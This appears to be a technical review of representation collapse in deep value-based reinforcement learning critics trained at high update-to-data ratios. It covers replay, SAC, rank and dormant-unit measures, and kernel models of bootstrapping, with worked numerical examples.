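# Representation collapse in deep value-based reinforcement learning at high update-to-data ratios: causes and remedies

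## Replay, bootstrapping and the update-to-data ratio

Representation collapse is a failure of neural-network training in which the features a network computes from its inputs come to span only a few independent directions. In deep reinforcement learning it affects the network that predicts future reward, and it happens sooner when the agent makes many gradient updates for each step in its environment. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found it in Atari games and simulated control tasks, usually together with a drop in performance. Making more updates is the most obvious way to learn from little data, so the collapse limits how little data an agent can learn from.

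A reinforcement learning agent observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a next state s′. Together, (s, a, r, s′) is called a transition. The agent's policy, π, is its rule for choosing actions. The goal of training is to find a policy with a high return, which is the sum of future rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, commonly 0.99.

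### Training a critic on its own estimates

Value-based methods learn a Q-function. The Q-value of a state and action is the return to expect if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards:

Q(s,a) = E(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

Discounting limits how large a Q-value can be. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, no true Q-value can exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so a network that outputs 10,000 is overestimating.

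The network that estimates Q-values is the critic. It could learn from complete returns, but those vary a lot from one episode to the next. Most methods instead rely on the Bellman equation, by which the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. Training minimises the temporal-difference (TD) loss over stored transitions:

L(θ) = mean of (r + γQ̄(s′,a′) − Q(s,a))²

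Here θ denotes the critic's weights, and a′ is the action the agent would take in s′. In the target, r + γQ̄(s′,a′), only r comes from the environment. The second term uses the critic's own estimate at the next state, which is called bootstrapping.

In a task with a single reward of 1 for reaching a goal, the critic can at first learn only that the last action before the goal is worth 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the action before it then has a target of 0.99, the one before that a target of about 0.98, and so on back to the start. A long task therefore needs many rounds of fitting, and because each round uses targets produced by the previous one, errors in the value of later actions also spread to earlier ones.

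If the critic supplied its own targets, each update would also shift the targets it is trained to fit. The usual remedy is a target network, written Q̄, which is a delayed copy of the critic that supplies the targets instead. In many agents, its weights θ̄ are a running average of the critic's weights θ, updated by θ̄ ← (1 − τ)θ̄ + τθ with a small τ.

### The replay buffer

The transitions come from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), which kept the last N transitions and drew training batches from them uniformly at random. Replay allows one transition to be used in many updates. Random draws also break up the strong correlation between consecutive frames, which lowers the variance of the updates. They average over many past behaviours too, which smooths learning.

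Most transitions in the replay buffer come from older policies, so the algorithm has to be off-policy, meaning that it can learn about one policy from actions that another policy chose. Q-learning is off-policy because its target uses the largest Q-value in the next state s′, whatever action the agent took there. The standard DQN buffer holds one million transitions and drops the oldest to make room for the newest. Researchers have proposed many more sophisticated sampling rules, but uniform sampling remains the default, as *Diversity-Aware Experience Replay via Statistical Leverage Scores* (2026) notes.

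### Soft actor-critic

DQN compares the Q-values of a short list of actions, such as joystick moves. A robot joint can take any torque in a range, so its actions can't be listed this way. Actor-critic methods add another network, the actor, which outputs the policy directly, and train it to choose actions to which the critic assigns high Q-values. Most experiments on high update ratios in continuous control use soft actor-critic (SAC), which *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced. "Soft" refers to a bonus for randomness. The agent maximises reward plus α times the entropy of its policy, which keeps it exploring.

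SAC trains two critics and takes the smaller of their two estimates, because a policy that seeks out high Q-values will otherwise seek out overestimates. For a transition from the buffer, the target is

y = r + γ(min(Q̄₁(s′,a′), Q̄₂(s′,a′)) − α log π(a′|s′))

with a′ freshly sampled from the current actor. Each critic minimises its squared distance to y. The actor minimises α log π(a|s) − min(Q₁(s,a), Q₂(s,a)) over states from the buffer and actions of its own. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Actor-Critic*, describe the effect as pulling the policy towards a distribution in which an action's probability is proportional to exp(Q/α). Since a′ comes from the current actor, the buffer may hold nothing like it, and then no stored reward directly checks the critic's estimate for that action.

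A revised version, in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), adjusts α automatically and has become a common reference point. The actor picks an action, and the resulting transition goes into the buffer. The learner then draws a batch of 256 transitions, takes a gradient step on both critics and then on the actor, adjusts α, and updates the target weights with τ = 0.005. By default, the learner does this once per environment step.

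With that value of τ, about 37 per cent of the old target weights remain after 200 updates. The target network therefore lags the critic by some 200 steps of experience at one update per step, but by only about six at 32 updates per step. The critic still gets about 200 updates in those six steps, but hardly any new data.

### Features and singular values

The last layer of the critic is linear, so the Q-value is a dot product:

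Q(s,a) = w·φ(s,a)

The feature vector φ(s,a) is the output of the last hidden layer, and w holds the weights of the final layer. In the default SAC critic, φ has 256 entries. All the network's nonlinear computation is in the layers that compute φ, and the final layer can only take a weighted sum of its entries.

For a set of n state-action pairs, stack the feature vectors as rows. The result is the feature matrix Φ, with n rows and d columns, and the n Q-values are the entries of Φw. Any such matrix splits into a sum

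Φ = σ₁p₁q₁ᵀ + σ₂p₂q₂ᵀ + … + σ_d p_d q_dᵀ

where the p's are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, as are the q's, and σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 are the singular values. Each one measures how far the features spread along one direction. If two units always give identical outputs, they contribute a single direction between them, and one singular value drops to zero. A direction with a tiny singular value is almost useless to the critic, because the final layer would need a huge weight along it to change any Q-value. Measures of effective rank count, by slightly different rules, how many singular values are large enough to matter. Kumar and colleagues compute theirs on a batch from the replay buffer.

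Agents built for high update-to-data ratios often use layer normalisation, batch normalisation or weight decay in the critic. Layer normalisation shifts and rescales a layer's activations so that, for each input, they have zero mean and unit variance across the layer's units. Batch normalisation does the same for each unit's activations across the inputs in a batch. Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each update.

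### Why agents make more updates per step

The update-to-data ratio, U, is the number of gradient updates per environment step. Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) studied it as the "replay ratio" in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*. DQN on Atari makes one update every four steps, so U = 0.25. Standard SAC has U = 1. Work on high-ratio training mostly uses values between 4 and 32. *R2R2* (2026) describes a recent trend towards about 20, and Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) ran SAC at 8 and 32 in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*.

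The motive for raising the update-to-data ratio is sample efficiency. Extra environment steps are easy to collect in simulation, but on a real robot they take time and wear out the hardware. Haarnoja and colleagues trained a small four-legged robot to walk in 160,000 steps, about two hours of real-world training, and remarked that too many falls would eventually damage it. Teaching a robotic hand to turn a valve from camera images took 300,000 steps and 20 hours. Gradient updates need only a processor, and a critic trained with few of them has probably not learned everything it could from its replay buffer.

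Under good conditions the trade works. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, measured how much data an agent needs to reach a fixed level of performance, on 12 tasks from three benchmark suites. The requirement D fell with the ratio as a power law above a floor:

D(U) ≈ D_min + (β/U)^α

Here β and α are fitted constants (this α is unrelated to SAC's entropy weight), and D_min is the minimum amount of data needed, however many updates are made. Raising U reduces the data needed but increases computation, which scales roughly as 10 × parameters × batch size × U × D(U). *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) adds that the updates must run one after another, so a higher ratio lengthens the run without needing much more memory.

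Those curves depend on tuning. Rybkin and colleagues lowered both the batch size and the learning rate as the ratio went up, and for one of the suites they used a critic with a larger, more modern architecture. They also warn that raising the ratio naively can make performance worse. D'Oro, Schwarzer and colleagues write in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Breaking the Replay Ratio Barrier* that more updates are an intuitive way to improve efficiency but are associated with performance collapse in practice.

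Early evidence of harm from high update-to-data ratios is hard to interpret. Fedus and colleagues found that Rainbow, an improved DQN, scored a median 56.8 per cent lower at a ratio of 2.5 than at its default of 0.25. But they held the total number of gradient updates fixed, so the high-ratio agent also saw only a tenth as much of the game. The effect of more updates also depends on the task. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) reports that its agent kept gaining from higher ratios on the Atari game BankHeist but did best at low ratios on Breakout.

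### How often the learner sees each transition

The ratio understates how heavily a high-ratio agent reuses its data, because every update draws a whole batch. Suppose the batch size is B, sampling is uniform and the buffer keeps everything. At step t the buffer holds t transitions and the learner makes U·B draws, so a given transition can expect U·B/t of them. Adding this up from step i, when the transition arrives, to the end of the run at step T gives

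expected draws ≈ U·B·ln(T/i)

Kang, Hu and colleagues (2025) prove upper and lower bounds of this form in *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control*.

With U = 32 and B = 256, the learner draws 8,192 transitions per environment step. In a run of 500,000 steps, it draws the transition from step 5,000 about 37,700 times, the one from step 250,000 about 5,700 times, and one that arrives 1,000 steps before the end about 16 times. The average is close to 8,192 draws per transition, but the 63 per cent of transitions collected after roughly step 184,000 get fewer. The most heavily used transitions come from the start of training, when the policy was at its worst.

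| Agent | Updates per step | Batch size | Average draws per transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN on Atari | 0.25 | 32 | 8 |
| Data-efficient Rainbow | 1 | 32 | 32 |
| Standard SAC | 1 | 256 | 256 |
| SAC in Kang and colleagues' test | 10 | 256 | 2,560 |
| SAC at a ratio of 32 | 32 | 256 | 8,192 |

The batch sizes for DQN and the data-efficient version of Rainbow come from *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019). The skew towards old data arises while the buffer is filling. Once the buffer is full and discards its oldest entries, each new transition stays for the same number of steps and is drawn U·B times on average. Many high-ratio experiments end before the usual million-transition buffer fills, so the logarithmic formula for expected draws applies throughout.

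### Repeated data in supervised learning

Reusing data need not do much damage on its own. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained language models on repeated text and found that a token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. With the amount of unique text fixed, held-out loss kept falling until about 15 passes for a 127-million-parameter model and about 4 for a 2-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning tolerates repetition even better. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the best stopping point by validation loss was about two passes, but the models' judged task scores held steady or rose through eight. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that many passes over a small set of worked solutions gave better results than a single pass over larger sets with the same number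 of updates.

Fifteen passes are far fewer than 8,192 draws, and the language models also got worse past their optimum, so a critic at a ratio of 32 might have overfitted by seeing its data too often. Ordinary overfitting would give it a low loss on its training data and a high loss elsewhere. Kang and colleagues instead found a critic that still fitted its own training data badly after millions of updates. They trained SAC at a ratio of 10, with layer normalisation after every dense layer, and the critic's loss over the entire buffer stayed well above that of agents whose networks they had periodically reinitialised.

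Kumar and colleagues ran a control experiment to separate the effect of the amount of training from the effect of the kind of target. They used a gridworld, a maze small enough to calculate the optimal Q-values exactly. The network's features kept a high effective rank when it was trained by ordinary regression onto those values, but the rank fell when it was trained on bootstrapped targets, and fell earlier when the agent made more updates per step.

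## How loss of representation is measured

The gridworld comparison depends on a rule for deciding which singular values count. The textbook rank counts every value that is not exactly zero, so it may stay at the full width of the layer throughout a collapse. Researchers use several other rules, two of which are called "effective rank". Other measures count inactive units or test how well the network can still learn something new.

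### Counting directions

Kumar and colleagues add up the singular values from the largest down until they reach a fixed share of the total:

srank(Φ) = smallest k for which (σ₁ + … + σ_k) / (σ₁ + … + σ_d) ≥ 1 − δ

They set δ = 0.01, so this thresholded rank is the number of directions that carry 99 per cent of the total. Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, prefer a variant with squared singular values:

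smallest k for which (σ₁² + … + σ_k²) / (σ₁² + … + σ_d²) > 1 − δ

Squaring the singular values connects this measure to principal component analysis. The k directions it counts are enough to reproduce the feature matrix with a relative squared error below 1 per cent. Squaring gives large singular values more weight, so the count is usually lower than it would be without squaring.

Roy and Vetterli's effective rank, from 2007, has no cut-off. It turns the singular values into proportions, pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + … + σ_d), and takes the exponential of their entropy:

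erank(Φ) = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the result is k. If the k nonzero values are unequal, the result is less than k and need not be a whole number. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses this version for SAC at high update-to-data ratios.

All these formulas divide by a total, so multiplying every feature by the same constant has no effect on them. The numerical feature rank of Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, does depend on scale. For a feature matrix with n rows, it is

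ρ(Φ) = number of singular values for which σᵢ / √n > ε

Dividing by √n corrects for the number of sampled states, since singular values grow as rows are added. Lyle and colleagues chose not to correct for the size of the features because they wanted to detect a collapse in which every state's features shrink towards zero.

Suppose a feature matrix has singular values of 10, 4, 1, 0.1 and 0.05 after division by √n. They add up to 15.15, and the largest three make up 99.01 per cent of that, just over the 99 per cent threshold, so the thresholded rank is 3. The squares add up to about 117, and the largest two make up 99.1 per cent of that, so the squared variant gives 2. As proportions of their sum, the singular values are 0.660, 0.264, 0.066, 0.007 and 0.003. The entropy of these proportions is 0.857, so the entropy-based rank is exp(0.857), or about 2.4. All five singular values exceed a cut-off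 of ε = 0.01, so the numerical feature rank is 5.

| Measure | Original values | All values divided by 10,000 | Largest value multiplied by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholded rank, δ = 0.01 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Squared variant, δ = 0.01 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Entropy rank | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Numerical feature rank, ε = 0.01 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Uniform shrinkage is a loss if the measure is meant to reflect how fast a critic learns, but not if it is meant to reflect only which Q-values the critic can output. A critic with features 10,000 times smaller and final-layer weights 10,000 times larger outputs the same Q-values. But when plain gradient descent trains only the final layer, the error along each direction shrinks at a rate proportional to the square of that direction's singular value, so the smaller features slow learning by a factor of 100 million. This supports using an absolute cut-off, but the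 cut-off is crude. The numerical feature rank counts the direction with value 0.05 and the one with value 10 equally, although the first learns 40,000 times more slowly.

The last column of the table shows that the relative measures can drop to 1 even when four of the five directions are exactly as large as before. An offset shared by the features of all states can have this effect, because none of the formulas subtracts the average feature vector. Many critics use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. Their features are never negative, so part of the largest singular value usually reflects what all states have in common. If that part grows, the relative ranks fall even if the differences between states stay the same.

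The measures tend to be correlated, but not always strongly. Moalla and colleagues tracked the four above, plus the default rank function of the PyTorch library, in agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an on-policy method. Average correlations between pairs of measures ranged from 0.51 to 0.99. The entropy rank and the squared variant agreed well with each other, as did the numerical feature rank and PyTorch's. The thresholded rank agreed more closely with one pair or the other depending on the tasks and the activation function. When the correlation is as low as 0.51, two papers using different measures could easily describe the same run differently.

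### Counting inactive units

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, score each unit by its average absolute activation over a set of inputs, relative to the rest of its layer:

sᵢ = mean |hᵢ| / (average of mean |h| over all units in the layer)

A unit is τ-dormant if sᵢ ≤ τ. Sokar and colleagues used τ = 0 for most of their analysis, and 0.025 or 0.1 when choosing units to reinitialise.

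Suppose a layer has four units with average activations of 2, 1, 0.98 and 0.02. The layer average is 1, so each unit's score equals its average activation. The last unit is dormant at τ = 0.025 but not at τ = 0. The paper describes the scores as summing to 1 within a layer, but by its formula they average 1. The difference matters when setting the threshold, because if the scores in a 512-unit layer summed to 1, an ordinary unit would score about 0.002 and count as dormant at τ = 0.025.

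Because the score is relative to the layer average, a unit can become dormant without any change in its own output. If the first unit's average activation rises from 2 to 198, the layer average becomes 50 and the scores become 3.96, 0.02, 0.0196 and 0.0004. The other three units are now dormant, although their outputs are the same as before. *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025) avoids this by using an absolute cut-off, for example 0.00001, but cites Sokar and colleagues for the computation. With that cut-off, no unit in the example is dormant before or after the change.

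Dormancy and rank measure partly the same loss. A unit that outputs zero for every input adds a column of zeros to the feature matrix, so if 200 of the 256 units in the last hidden layer are silent, the rank cannot exceed 56 by any of the formulas. Silent units in earlier layers do not limit the rank this way, because a few active units can feed many later ReLUs that switch on at different points, and the outputs of those ReLUs can span many directions.

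A layer can also have low rank when every unit is active. For example, if all 256 units in a layer give the same positive output as each other, and that output varies from state to state, each unit has a score of exactly 1 and none is dormant. But the features lie along a single line, so the rank is 1.

Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026), in *Load Balancing Neurons*, measured dormant units and effective rank on the same runs, using image classifiers trained on changing tasks. On a long sequence of two-class problems, the untreated network had the most dormant units and by far the lowest effective rank, about 92 compared with 257 to 333 for networks with batch normalisation and weight decay. On a task that kept adding new classes, the share of dormant units ranged from under 5 per cent to 62 per cent depending on the training method, but effective rank did not order the methods consistently.

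The same paper proposes the firing rate, the fraction of inputs for which a ReLU is switched on. A rate near zero means a dead unit. A rate near 100 per cent means the unit just passes on a weighted sum of its inputs and adds nothing nonlinear. A dormancy score can't reveal this, because a ReLU that outputs 100 on one input in a hundred has the same average activation as one that always outputs 1. In the two-class experiment, Robine and colleagues found that recycling dormant units removed most of the dead ones but left many firing on 75 to 95 per cent of inputs, and accuracy was lower than with the other treatments. They argue for rates near 50 per cent, where each unit's on-off state carries the most information. Units could still duplicate one another at that rate, so a balanced firing rate does not guarantee a high rank.

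### Gradient-based measures

An activation describes what a unit outputs now. Whether the unit can change depends on the gradient it receives, and several papers from 2025 and 2026 measure that instead. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, keep the form of the dormancy score but replace activations with gradient magnitudes:

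Gᵢ = mean ‖∇ᵢL‖ / (average of mean ‖∇L‖ over all units in the layer)

Under this measure, called GraMa, a unit is inactive if Gᵢ ≤ τ. GraMa takes little extra computation because backpropagation has already computed the gradients.

GraMa is meant for networks in which activations are a poor guide. In a residual network, a layer's output is added to a shortcut that bypasses the layer, so an activation recorded after the addition mixes the unit's contribution with the shortcut's. Normalisation layers rescale outputs, which makes a recorded value less informative about its unit. Activations are also less reliable with functions other than ReLU. A leaky ReLU still passes gradient when its output is close to zero. A tanh unit stuck near 1 or −1 has almost no gradient, but its activation is near the maximum size, so its high dormancy score marks it as active.

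Liu and colleagues tested this on BRO-net, a critic with residual connections and layer normalisation, in a task where a simulated dog learns to walk. Choosing which units to reset by their activation selected many with large gradients and missed many with small ones. Pruning the units that GraMa flagged did little harm to performance, which suggests that those units were dispensable, but this evidence comes from one task and four seeds.

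In a plain ReLU network, an exactly dormant unit outputs zero for every input, so it is on the flat part of the ReLU and no gradient reaches its incoming weights. The published formula takes the gradient with respect to the unit's output, but that gradient can be nonzero even when the unit is dormant, so an implementation should use the gradient with respect to the incoming weights. A small gradient does not imply that a unit is dormant, because an active unit can also have one if it already does what is needed to keep the loss low.

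*Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He and Liu, 2025) defines a unit as "silent" if its activation and the gradient with respect to its incoming weights are both zero. The gradient condition is redundant for a ReLU that outputs exactly zero on every input, but it can make a large difference when the activation threshold is above zero.

In *PRIME*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2026) measured dormancy by activation and by gradient in a network that controls a team of simulated drones. In the first layer of the policy network, about 45 per cent of units were dormant by activation but only about 17 per cent by gradient. At least three-fifths of the units dormant by activation therefore still received appreciable gradient. In the second layer of the value network, both measures flagged about 62 per cent. Much of the gap between the measures probably comes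 from the thresholds. Qiu and colleagues set τ = 0.5 for activations, so a unit counts as dormant at or below half its layer's average, and 0.08 for gradients. With the much lower thresholds of Sokar and colleagues, fewer units would have looked dormant by activation.

The importance of a unit's gradient also depends on the size of its weights. A gradient of norm 0.1 is substantial for a unit whose incoming weights have norm 0.1 but negligible for one whose weights have norm 10. *Stagnant Neuron* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides each unit's gradient norm by the norm of its incoming weights, averages this ratio over an interval of training, and then divides the result by the layer average. It calls units that score below 0.25 "stagnant". In cooperative multi-agent tasks, the share of stagnant units changed differently over training from both the share of dormant units and the share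 identified by GraMa.

None of these gradient measures gives the size of an update. Adam, the usual optimiser in deep reinforcement learning, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its magnitude, so a weight with consistently small gradients can still receive updates of ordinary size.

### Testing what the network can still learn

Rank and dormancy are indirect evidence about plasticity. Lyle and colleagues' target-fitting capacity measures it by training the network on something new:

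C = average over targets f and inputs x of (g_θ′(x) − f(x))²

Here g is the network, and θ′ are its weights after a fixed amount of training to fit f, starting from the current weights θ. C is an error, so a higher value means less capacity. Moalla and colleagues call this error "capacity loss".

To measure how well an agent's network can still fit new targets, Lyle and colleagues save a copy of the network partway through training and draw inputs from the agent's replay buffer. They then randomly initialise a second network and use its outputs on those inputs as targets. They train the saved copy to match these targets for 50,000 steps and record the remaining error.

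The agent's own targets would be a poor test of a critic's capacity to learn. In a game where the agent has not yet found any reward, a critic that outputs zero everywhere fits its bootstrapped targets perfectly, even if it can no longer output anything else. A network's current outputs do not reveal its capacity either. Two critics may both output zero for every state, one because its final-layer weights are zero and the other because all its last hidden ReLUs are off. The first can start learning at once, but the second can change only its final bias, which shifts every Q-value equally.

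Training each saved network to fit a set of targets is the most direct of the measures, but it also takes the most compute. Lyle and colleagues offer the numerical feature rank as an approximation that needs less compute, because it reflects how easily the final layer alone could separate the states. The result of the direct test depends on the training budget, the optimiser, the targets and the inputs. Moalla and colleagues took their inputs from states that the random target network had visited, not from the agent's replay buffer. Those inputs resemble the start of training, so they may give a different result from replay-buffer inputs if the agent has since moved on to other states.

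### Why readings differ between experiments

The feature matrix has one row per sampled state, so its rank cannot exceed the number of states sampled. Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*, therefore require at least as many sampled states as features. A batch of 256 states is just enough for the default SAC critic, which has 256 features. Bu and colleagues' critics are 2,048 units wide, so the same batch would cap their measured rank at 256 even if the true rank were higher. Lyle and colleagues sampled 5,000 states.

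These measurements depend on which states are sampled as well as how many. Kumar and colleagues sample the replay buffer, Moalla and colleagues use fresh experience from the current policy, and Bu and colleagues use a separate batch that they keep out of training. A more varied sample can raise the rank with no change to the weights. Dormancy also depends on the sample. In Qiu and colleagues' experiment, three drones shared one policy network, and between 5 and 18 per cent of the units in its layers were dormant on some drones' observations but not on others'. The value network, which received a description of the whole team's situation, had almost no such units.

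These measures are even harder to compare between architectures. Gulcehre and colleagues found that changing the activation function or adding an auxiliary loss could raise the thresholded rank without improving performance. Dead units are easy to define for a ReLU, but Moalla and colleagues point out that the count for tanh depends on an arbitrary threshold. A single figure for the whole network also may not show which layers are affected. In Robine and colleagues' two-class experiment, the first two layers of the untreated network stayed active while the later ones became almost inactive.

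The measured fall in rank depends on the starting point. Bu and colleagues call a configuration collapsed if the median run's final rank is below 60 per cent of its peak and the median final dormant share is above half. In most of their runs, rank peaked before training, when the critic's random features spread over many directions. They therefore also report the fall from the highest rank after learning begins, which leaves out the initial drop.

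## How repeated bootstrapped fitting lowers feature rank

Kumar and colleagues named the loss of rank implicit under-parameterisation because a critic with plenty of weights comes to behave like one with too few. They measured the thresholded rank on batches of 2,048 transitions for DQN on Atari games, SAC on simulated robots from the Gym benchmark, and a small Q-network in gridworlds. Their experiments link the fall in rank to bootstrapping fairly firmly, but their two mathematical models of why it happens rest on much stronger assumptions.

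### Offline and online runs

The effect was most consistent in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset and the update-to-data ratio therefore has no upper limit. The Atari critics had 512 features and trained on 2.5 million transitions from an earlier DQN agent's experience. After an initial period of learning, the rank of these features fell, often until only 20 to 100 directions were active. Returns tended to peak around when the rank began to fall, then got worse. A dataset four times as large did not prevent the collapse.

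Another well-known problem for offline agents is that the learned policy may prefer actions that are rare in the dataset. Kumar and colleagues therefore repeated the test with conservative Q-learning, an algorithm designed to handle that mismatch. Its feature rank and performance deteriorated similarly.

In their online runs, Kumar and colleagues varied the number of updates per environment step. On five Atari games, DQN's rank fell earlier and its scores were lower at higher ratios. Rainbow showed the same pattern across 16 games. In four of the five DQN games, rank was still lower at higher ratios when plotted against the number of gradient updates, so the earlier fall does not seem to come only from high-ratio agents having made more updates by a given environment step. They attributed the remaining difference to the data, which changes less from one update to the next when the ratio is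 high.

With SAC, rank rose at high update-to-data ratios and performance was good on the simulated robots HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, but both fell on Ant, a more complex robot. Plain DQN's rank can also rise during bootstrapped training. In *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), DQN's thresholded rank on a simplified version of Breakout rose from about 107 to 119 out of 128 over some 40 million steps.

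A drop in rank can be harmless, so Kumar and colleagues tested whether the critic's features had lost useful information. In a 256-cell gridworld, they fitted the optimal Q-values with a linear function of the features, and the fitting error rose as the rank fell. An exact linear fit can compensate for a small singular value with a large weight, so the rising error suggests that the features had lost information about the optimal values. In a variant where each cell had a separate input, the rank stayed within about five of its level under supervised training, and the error fell. The optimal Q-values for Atari are unknown, but the TD error in those games tended to be higher where the rank had fallen further.

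### Separating bootstrapping from its side effects

Kumar and colleagues describe bootstrapped training as fitted Q-iteration. Each round uses the previous Q-function to compute a target for every stored transition, then trains the network towards those targets for a number of gradient steps. Unlike in ordinary regression, the targets change between rounds and come from the network itself, and each round normally starts from the previous round's weights. In control problems, the policy also changes. The control experiments removed different combinations of these properties.

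| Control | Network supplies its own targets | Targets change | Weights carry over | Effect on rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinitialise the network every round | Yes | Yes | No | Fell |
| Evaluate one fixed policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fell |
| Regress on exact values of the current policy | No | Yes | Yes | Little or no fall |
| Regress on Monte Carlo returns | No | No | Yes | Rose, then levelled off |

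A Monte Carlo return is the discounted sum of the rewards observed after a transition. On five Atari games, replacing bootstrapped targets with these returns removed the collapse, while evaluating a fixed policy by bootstrapping did not. Monte Carlo returns are also noisier than bootstrapped targets and do not change, and either property might have kept the rank up. The gridworld control with exact values is evidence against both explanations, because its targets had no noise and changed with the policy. Both successful controls used targets that did not come from the network.

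In *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) consider the neural tangent kernel, a matrix of dot products between the gradients of the network's output at different inputs. In a sufficiently wide network with random weights, this matrix has full rank with probability 1, which helps gradient descent reach zero training error. A critic that starts from the previous round's solution loses that guarantee, though its kernel may still have full rank. Starting from old weights also cannot be the whole cause of the fall in feature rank, because in the gridworld reinitialisation control, feature rank fell even when every round began from random weights.

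### Bootstrapping as repeated kernel regression

The first model treats the critic as a kernel machine, which is a good approximation for extremely wide networks trained with small steps. Kumar and colleagues assume a fixed policy and a fixed dataset. In each round the critic minimises its squared error on the targets plus a smoothness penalty of strength c, which stands in for stopping gradient descent early. On the training data, the solution is

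Q = Ay, with A = G(cI + G)⁻¹

where y is the vector of targets and G is a matrix that records how similar the kernel considers each pair of inputs. Along an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue g, the fit reproduces only a fraction g/(g + c) of the target. With c = 1, this is 99 per cent for g = 99 but 50 per cent for g = 1.

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, had already analysed repeated training of a model of this kind on its own outputs. Each round multiplies by A again, so the poorly fitted directions shrink and the model can use fewer and fewer basis functions. A few rounds may reduce overfitting, but more rounds lead to underfitting.

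In reinforcement learning the target also contains the reward, and the transition matrix P moves value between states. Starting from Q₀ = 0 and writing S = γPA, the rounds unroll as follows:

Q₁ = AR

Q₂ = A(R + γPAR) = A(I + S)R

Q_k = A(I + S + S² + … + S^(k−1))R = A·M_k·R

The matrix M_k combines the effects of all the rounds. If λ is an eigenvalue of S, the matching eigenvalue of M_k is 1 + λ + … + λ^(k−1), or (1 − λᵏ)/(1 − λ). Kumar and colleagues prove that when S is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, the singular values of M_k become more unequal in every round, so its thresholded rank never rises.

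Suppose S has eigenvalues 0.95 and 0.5. The last column of the table shows the ratio for a model that trains only on its own outputs and multiplies by the same two factors each round.

| Round k | Singular value of M_k for 0.95 | Singular value of M_k for 0.5 | Smaller ÷ larger | Smaller ÷ larger without rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 1.95 | 1.5 | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 3.71 | 1.88 | 0.51 | 0.08 |
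| 10 | 8.03 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 0.002 |
| Limit | 20 | 2 | 0.1 | 0 |

Without rewards, the weaker direction disappears. Rewards prevent this because every round adds the original reward vector again along both directions. The ratio of the weaker direction to the stronger settles at (1 − 0.95)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.1, so the weaker direction still holds 9 per cent of the total. The thresholded rank stays at 2.

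This limit also applies to larger matrices. If all the eigenvalues of S lie between 0 and 0.99, the singular values of M_k lie between 1 and 100. In a 512-dimensional matrix, even the most unequal singular values within these limits need 255 directions to hold 99 per cent of their sum. M_k alone therefore cannot produce a fall in feature rank to between 20 and 100.

M_k also becomes more unequal even without a smoothness penalty. With c = 0, A is the identity matrix and the recursion is exact value iteration, which converges to the correct Q-values. The first four columns of the table show this case for an environment whose γP has eigenvalues 0.95 and 0.5. Some of the fall in rank therefore occurs simply because the critic is learning to account for future rewards.

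The penalty adds a further loss, which grows when each imperfect fit becomes the next target. Suppose γ = 0.99 and P has the same eigenvalue, 0.9, along two directions, so the exact Q-function weights them equally. Suppose also that the kernel fits 99 per cent of one and 50 per cent of the other. A single regression on the exact values would give them weights in the ratio 0.5/0.99, or about 0.51. Repeated bootstrapping gives each direction a weight of a/(1 − γpa), where a is the fitted fraction and p is the eigenvalue of P. The weights are then 8.4 and 0.9, a ratio of 0.11.

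In the gridworld, Kumar and colleagues found that the rank collapsed further with 200 gradient steps per round than with 10. By this account, more steps should instead reduce the collapse, since they correspond to a smaller c. Reducing c to a tenth of its value raises the ratio in the example from 0.11 to 0.53.

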